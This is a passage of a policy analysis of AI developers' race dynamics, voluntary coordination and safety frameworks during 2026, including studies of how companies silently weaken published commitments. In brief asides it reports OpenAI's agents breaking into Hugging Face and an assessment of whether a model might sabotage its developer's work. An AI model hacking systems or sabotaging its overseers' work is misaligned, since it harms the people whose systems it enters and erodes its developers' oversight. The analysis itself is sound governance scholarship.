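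A developer that expects its rival to believe its promise not to race would get 4 by keeping the promise and only 3 by breaking it, so it has no reason to plan a deception from the start. Lying benefits only a developer that will race in any case, perhaps because it has already paid for a huge training run or because its chief executive does not believe in the danger. How far the promise can be trusted then depends on how common such developers are. A modest penalty for breaking the promise would also help. If it reduced a developer's payoff by more than 1, a determined racer that lied would end up with less than the 2 it would get by saying nothing and racing against a racing rival, so only sincere developers would make the promise.

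### When the parties need agreed terms

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races while its rival slows earns 5. If p is the probability that the rival slows, racing yields an expected 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing yields 4p. Slowing would be better only if p were above 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even a developer certain that its rival will slow does better by racing, so no signal of the rival's intentions, however honest, can make slowing the better choice.

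Agreed terms can help by changing the payoffs. Suppose every developer that races incurs a penalty F, and p is the probability a developer assigns to its rival slowing. Slowing is then better when p is above 2 − F. A penalty below 1 has no effect. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer will slow if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow, so the problem is again one of assurance, and signals matter. With a penalty above 2, slowing is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must be above 4 to achieve this, so the parties must also negotiate verification.

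Rivals who meet repeatedly may manage without a formal penalty. Suppose each slows as long as the other does, and after the first breach both race in every later round. The rival that breaches gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in each later one. Continuing to slow is worthwhile if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. This is a numerical example of Schelling's tacit bargaining, and it might suit companies that release models every few months, but each must notice when the other has stopped slowing. The arrangement also breaks down if one round might settle the whole contest. With a payoff of 20 for racing alone, the chance of another round would have to be at least about 89%.

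That matters because AI systems now help build their successors, so a small lead could grow quickly. But a developer that expects an uncontrolled system to harm its own maker should value racing alone less, and might put it at 3 rather than 5. Evidence about danger can therefore move the developers from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game, which a promise cannot do.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

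In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

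The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of them had considerable influence over their companies. But they signed as employees, and no company made even a conditional promise. The government had not agreed to anything either, so there was no agreement to enforce.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the statement helps establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in the assurance game because a developer that privately wants to slow down will still race if it thinks its rivals don't know it wants to slow down. A public list of signatories from competing companies makes this less likely.

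The statement is weaker evidence about which game the companies are in. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That would be true in either game, since a developer that slows alone gets nothing in both. Telling the two games apart would require knowing whether a company would still race if it were sure that all its rivals had slowed.

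### The calls of September 2026

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal for a slower race on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming this, not as halting training or technical progress.

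Only the first of the plan's three steps was unconditional. Anthropic immediately committed to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, required coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third required agreement with authoritarian governments.

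Amodei also argued that the democracies could slow by themselves only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed, because a longer delay would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His essay thus came close to a conditional offer to American rivals, with a further condition that depended on China.

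The replies came within nine hours of the essay's publication. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". He also called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

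This is good news for the assurance game because each of the four now had more reason to expect the others to slow down. Musk's reply was probably the most informative because it was the least expected. But the four had agreed only on a direction and had not settled terms. Berkowitz pointed out that it was not yet clear whether they meant the same thing by "slow" or by oversight. They also had a political reason to speak, since midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. A public promise of caution may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

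That night David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, proposed a test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier AI development without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". A refusal would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company would also refuse if it expected other rivals to race. The test has some force if the companies are in an assurance game, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just told each other publicly that they wanted to slow. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

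### Talks on a standards body, and antitrust law

While the chief executives exchanged posts, their companies were holding talks closer to a real negotiation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN coverage cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks had begun before the September alarm and grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

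By mid-September there was no report of agreed terms, so there was nothing to enforce. FINRA, by comparison, is a private body that can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires them to belong to it. An AI company that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary standards body. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted, among other things, channels for reporting failed tests to outsiders and a duty to fix what the testers find.

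Around the same time, Musk proposed that developers, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", test one another's models before release. Rivals have a strong motive to look for faults but also a motive to exaggerate them, and each company would be showing its unreleased work to competitors. OpenAI, meanwhile, backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. If it became law, a company could no longer gain an advantage by refusing them.

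Antitrust law complicates negotiation between AI companies. US law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint decision by the leading AI companies to train or release models more slowly could look like such an agreement. A company that slows down on its own runs much less legal risk. Companies are therefore fairly free to signal restraint but may break the law by negotiating it, even though the prisoner's dilemma requires negotiated terms. A private contract with a heavy penalty might not help either, since courts can refuse to enforce an illegal agreement.

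Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman sounded less worried. According to ABC News, he said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on the measure. A developer that lets evaluators into its own offices restricts nobody's output, and a shared testing standard is easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, because the courts generally protect petitions to the government from antitrust claims. This may partly explain why developers addressed so many appeals to Washington and so few to one another.

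### The White House agreement of 29 September

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the main American AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page text. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name follows Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

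The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models act as their developers intend. They also agreed to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board-level committee review reports on these controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the text as deliberately light-touch.

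None of these four points limits how fast anyone develops AI. In September the chief executives called for a slower pace, but two weeks later they signed a promise to supervise themselves while continuing development. The published promises did not depend on what the other signatories did, and the government announced no concession in return.

Nor did it announce any way to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement added no penalty for racing except the embarrassment of breaking a promise made to the president. The text does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and a credible threat of legislation could act as a penalty. But Duball noted that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Trump also told reporters that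 it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside evaluators.

Reactions to the agreement differed widely. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same words. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as largely a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the agreement leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That objection is serious, because a company that chooses what its auditors examine can pass an audit without becoming any safer.

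Like the voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023, the agreement is closer to a joint signal from several companies than to a completed negotiation. It still has some use because all six companies signed the same text. Journalists, investors and courts can ask each of them the same questions, and a company that refuses outside evaluation will find it harder to say that nobody expected it to accept.

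### The calls of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading developers spoke out again within hours of one another. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what each asked for.

Amodei's proposals to Congress included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government might also have the authority to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman,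 who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

These requests are compatible, but they involve different limits. Amodei's limit concerns time, OpenAI's concerns ability, and Burnham's is a principle that people can interpret in many ways. The waiting period comes closest to the kind of limit that Schelling thought rivals could settle on, since it is a plain number of days. But an inspector would have to establish when a company first used a model for research, and that use happens entirely inside the company.

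*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes how one company can influence others without negotiating. According to Amodei, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, it changes rivals' incentives without an agreement, because a careless company loses staff. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the story, and Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the whole field.

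The essay did not rely on this mechanism alone. Amodei wrote of the proposed limits that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which is consistent with seeing the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He added that Anthropic had already voluntarily taken first steps towards the framework and had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but this promise is much harder to check because no outsider can observe when a company's leaders change their minds.

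As of 2 December, no government had accepted any of these requests. VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay with no new laws or real enforcement, while the models kept improving.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture in response to Amodei's November proposals. He wrote that risk assessments and audits impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if a company sells a single family of models. Businesses that adapt many small models would have to pay these costs repeatedly.

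In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a supporter of regulation, had made a related criticism in September from the opposite political direction. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A uniform slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, so whoever is ahead when it begins has the most to gain. On this view, even if Amodei's warning were sincere, it would be a poor reason to let his company design the rules.

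In response to Sacks, VandeHei and Allen cite safety advocates' long-standing argument that smaller models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards remain. This argument counters the claim that there is no public interest in regulating small models, but it doesn't address the complaint about cost. A law could exempt models below some level of capability, which would spare most of the businesses Sacks has in mind but would not reduce the risk from small models.

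The charge also fits some of the proposals better than others. A fixed-price audit favours large companies. A 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for research would fall mainly on the companies that do the most automated research, including Anthropic. Anthropic's own six-week delay set it back whether or not anyone followed, which a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have avoided. But six weeks is a small setback if the delay helps bring about a law that holds every competitor back for longer.

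## Published safety promises: how they bind, how they are revised and whether they are kept

A developer can publish rules for its own conduct without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic was the first to do so, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. By publishing a framework, a company tries to bind itself, and the main penalty for breaking its word is embarrassment.

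### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

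OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model, with preset scores that suggest it may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, weighs the results against other evidence and can ask for deeper study, so a high score alone isn't decisive. OpenAI also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

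OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

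The word "sufficiently" would make a breach hard for an outsider to prove. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. OpenAI could release a model with weak safeguards and still claim, perhaps sincerely, that they were sufficient.

The table compares OpenAI's framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025). The details for DeepMind come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change.

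| Part of the promise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold for AI that does AI research | A dramatic acceleration of AI progress overall | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| What the company will do | Publish its analysis of the risk and pursue its own safety goals | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Make a safety case, which it may update if it considers this necessary |
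| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Allowance for competitors | Promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors are careful | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | May consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |
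| Revision | The board approves changes after consulting a trust | The company revises the text and lists the main changes | The company revises the text and announces the main changes |

DeepMind has since published version 3.1, in which Zhu counts ten strengthened commitments, six weakened ones and eleven new ones.

Anthropic specifies its tests less fully than OpenAI does. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet describe in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. This may be an honest account of a young science, but it makes a breach harder to detect. At all three companies, employees judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and their employer would lose money if it had.

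### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt was first seriously tested in August 2026. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on 7 August the company concluded that its coming model Astra might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires.

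Many Astra workloads stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the strictest controls. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads that promise. OpenAI can argue that it had to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so by August. However, it devised many of those safeguards in the same weeks that it came to need them, and it judged for itself whether they were adequate.

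In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the text on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release.

The episode is some evidence that OpenAI's thresholds affect what it does, since the company accepted delays and a large computing bill. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the framework, because the break-in would have been a reason to tighten security anyway. If OpenAI had defined adequate safeguards for a Critical model in 2025, outsiders could have compared its conduct in August with a standard it had set before it had a model to sell.

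### Clauses about competitors

A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, so all three companies allow for this in some way. Anthropic has widened its allowance over time. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of danger and press the US government to regulate.

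OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the revision more starkly, reporting that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

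The condition that OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival is valuable because two developers who both followed it could not weaken their safeguards step by step in response to each other. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has made fewer unconditional promises but added stronger conditional ones for two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

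This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at no greater cost than that competitor, but it does not promise to delay. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since version 3.1 it has stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

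### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to replace a released model with a weaker one if it could not put the required safeguards, or an adequate temporary substitute, in place. If the missing safeguards were those against theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to replace a model or delete its weights.

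Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains none of these promises. The company had previously required itself to have security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing its most advanced models, but the new version makes this a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy.

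Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated research. Its old policy required it to explain how it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

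The timing looks bad, although the company had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, because it did not want to rely on a doubtful test result alone. It therefore did some of the work the old threshold would have required, but removed the obligation to show that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain those against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. It also added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company publicly grades its own progress on them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and gives its reasons for going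 ahead. If those reasons depend heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

Anthropic says the goals in its Roadmap are not hard commitments. It must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the new research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In most cases, then, Anthropic sets its own goals and reports on its own progress.

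Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. One was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Another was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

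Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of reaching the highest security levels. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

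Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, chiefly because Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved others to act. They don't think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead would have the same effect. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will drop their own promises to pause without adopting its new reports. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they think Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

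On reflection they became more positive, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the footnote about competitors had already made the promise conditional. But they accept that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, which gives those people a reason to discount its new promises.

### Whether a promise binds if its author can rewrite it

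A developer that can revise a promise can avoid the full penalty for breaking it. In the earlier example, a careless developer wanted a reputation worth 10 and had an 80% chance of breaking the promise that would earn it. Suppose it would lose 20 by breaking the promise, but only 3, through bad publicity, by weakening it beforehand. The developer will then weaken the promise whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient, so its expected loss is 2.4 instead of 16. That is less than the 10 it gains, so it will make the promise. Even a severe penalty for breaches would not deter careless developers, because they would never incur it.

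A developer can make its promises harder to revise. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice, a promise to pause would still apply to any model that triggered it during that time. Giving an outside body a veto would also make revision harder. The Trust has a say in some matters, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy.

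Since February, Anthropic has tightened parts of its policy and loosened others. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the group entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also specified that a model has not crossed the research threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. That is plausible, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that redefines it as models approach it.

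Revisable promises can still change how a company works. Anthropic says its policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that this led to more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests. It activated the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. That same month, shortly before it had to meet the security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the risks in question did not call for protection against them.

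Anthropic reported some small breaches after the first year of its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the danger was minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, since a careless company might have said nothing, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the list was complete.

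Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it won't follow. In their view, Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen behind, left it in place and used the footnote to proceed anyway, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. An unrealistic promise also does damage before anyone breaks it, because it gives staff a reason to interpret their test results as ambiguous.

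There is still a case for keeping the promise to pause. Even a company that would probably not pause might hesitate to release a dangerous model if it first had to break its word or publicly invoke an exception. A smaller promise might have preserved some of this deterrent. Few people believe a company would go through with an open-ended pause, because it could lose everything, but it could survive a fixed delay like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei asked Congress to require in November. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level.

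### What companies disclose about their revisions

Anthropic announced that it was ending its promise to pause and explained the decision at length. Many other changes to safety frameworks receive no such attention. The Midas Project, a non-profit monitor, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu's study, from September 2026, is the first systematic attempt to measure how common unannounced edits are.

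Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that have published one, and any statements the companies made about their revisions. Seven of the companies had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, ranging from "we must" to "we may". A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

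For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the strict standard, a change is silent unless the reader would learn both. Under the lenient standard, a change is not silent if the company's account mentions the commitment or the group it belongs to. A company could meet the lenient standard by writing that it had revised its safeguard requirements, without saying how.

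Of the 392 material changes that came with some account, 64% counted as silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The table gives the results for each revision under the strict standard.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
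| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI. The percentages exclude xAI because it published no account of its revisions, so a company that explains nothing avoids a bad score on this measure. In one of those revisions, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

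Some of the unannounced changes are easy to miss even when comparing both texts. DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to a rate of progress "e.g. 2x" that of 2020–2024. DeepMind dropped the number and the dates in version 3.0, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the second, it replaced that promise with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned the replacement.

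Long explanations of revisions were not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but it didn't mention that the company had dropped its commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its promises about security audits to a separate document written to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document of this kind in May, so readers may have to compare several texts to find everything a company has promised.

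A redline, which marks every edit, solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for the rewrite in February. It said the two main updates in version 3.1, issued in April, did not significantly change the substance. Zhu found five material changes in that version, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline showed all five. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, but not to list each change.

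Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48%. Neither figure shows whether a framework has become better or worse overall, because Zhu gives every commitment equal weight. Ending a promise to pause counts as one change, and so might reducing the number of staff who receive a report.

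Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions with an account. On the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the subject about equally often, but to be vaguer about the direction of the change when they weaken a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The employees who write the list of changes may be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

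The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and performed all the reliability checks, so an AI made by one of the companies in the study was used to assess that company's promises. Two further Claude models often differed from Zhu on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Agreement on this question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The models agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. The study also does not compare AI companies with other industries, where silent revision might be just as common.

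### Scores for keeping promises

Governments have also obtained safety promises from companies. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, in areas such as testing, security and public reporting. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, many of them the same ones, promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhu counts only twelve developers with a framework, so at least four of the Seoul signatories have not kept this promise, which is the easiest to check.

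The White House commitments are harder to assess because much of their wording is vague. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. For each question, a company received a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

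The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first group and only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

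The scores measure how much companies disclose about the things they promised to do, so a high score does not rule out a dangerous model. A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may have had good security and kept the details from potential thieves. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish the evidence. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own, so the promise had little to do with their business. A company could also earn a point for something it had been doing before it signed.

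Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 also has no monitoring system.

The AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is broader. A panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades in several areas, including their safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. The panel can mark a company down for a weak promise even if the company has fully kept it, which the yes-or-no method cannot do. However, the grades depend more on judgement, and the experts still rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

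## Company boards, trusts and staff as evidence of safety posture

A company can rewrite its own safety promises. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years of tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. A governance structure can be better evidence of a company's safety posture because it gives someone else the power to stop the company. Founders who hand over that power lose some control of their business, and they lose more if they intend to take large risks, since an independent board would have more reason to stop them. Spence's theory requires this kind of difference for a signal to be informative.

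The power to restrain a company is evidence of its safety posture only if that power is real, and press releases rarely give enough detail to tell. A director will hesitate to oppose a chief executive who can dismiss them. A right to give advice is weaker than a veto, and a veto is useless to someone who learns of a model after its release. Founders who can amend the rules can abolish the veto when it becomes inconvenient. If a power has never been used, its holders may be afraid to use it.

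*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a similar standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An organisation is accountable if others can observe its conduct and a competent body can demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

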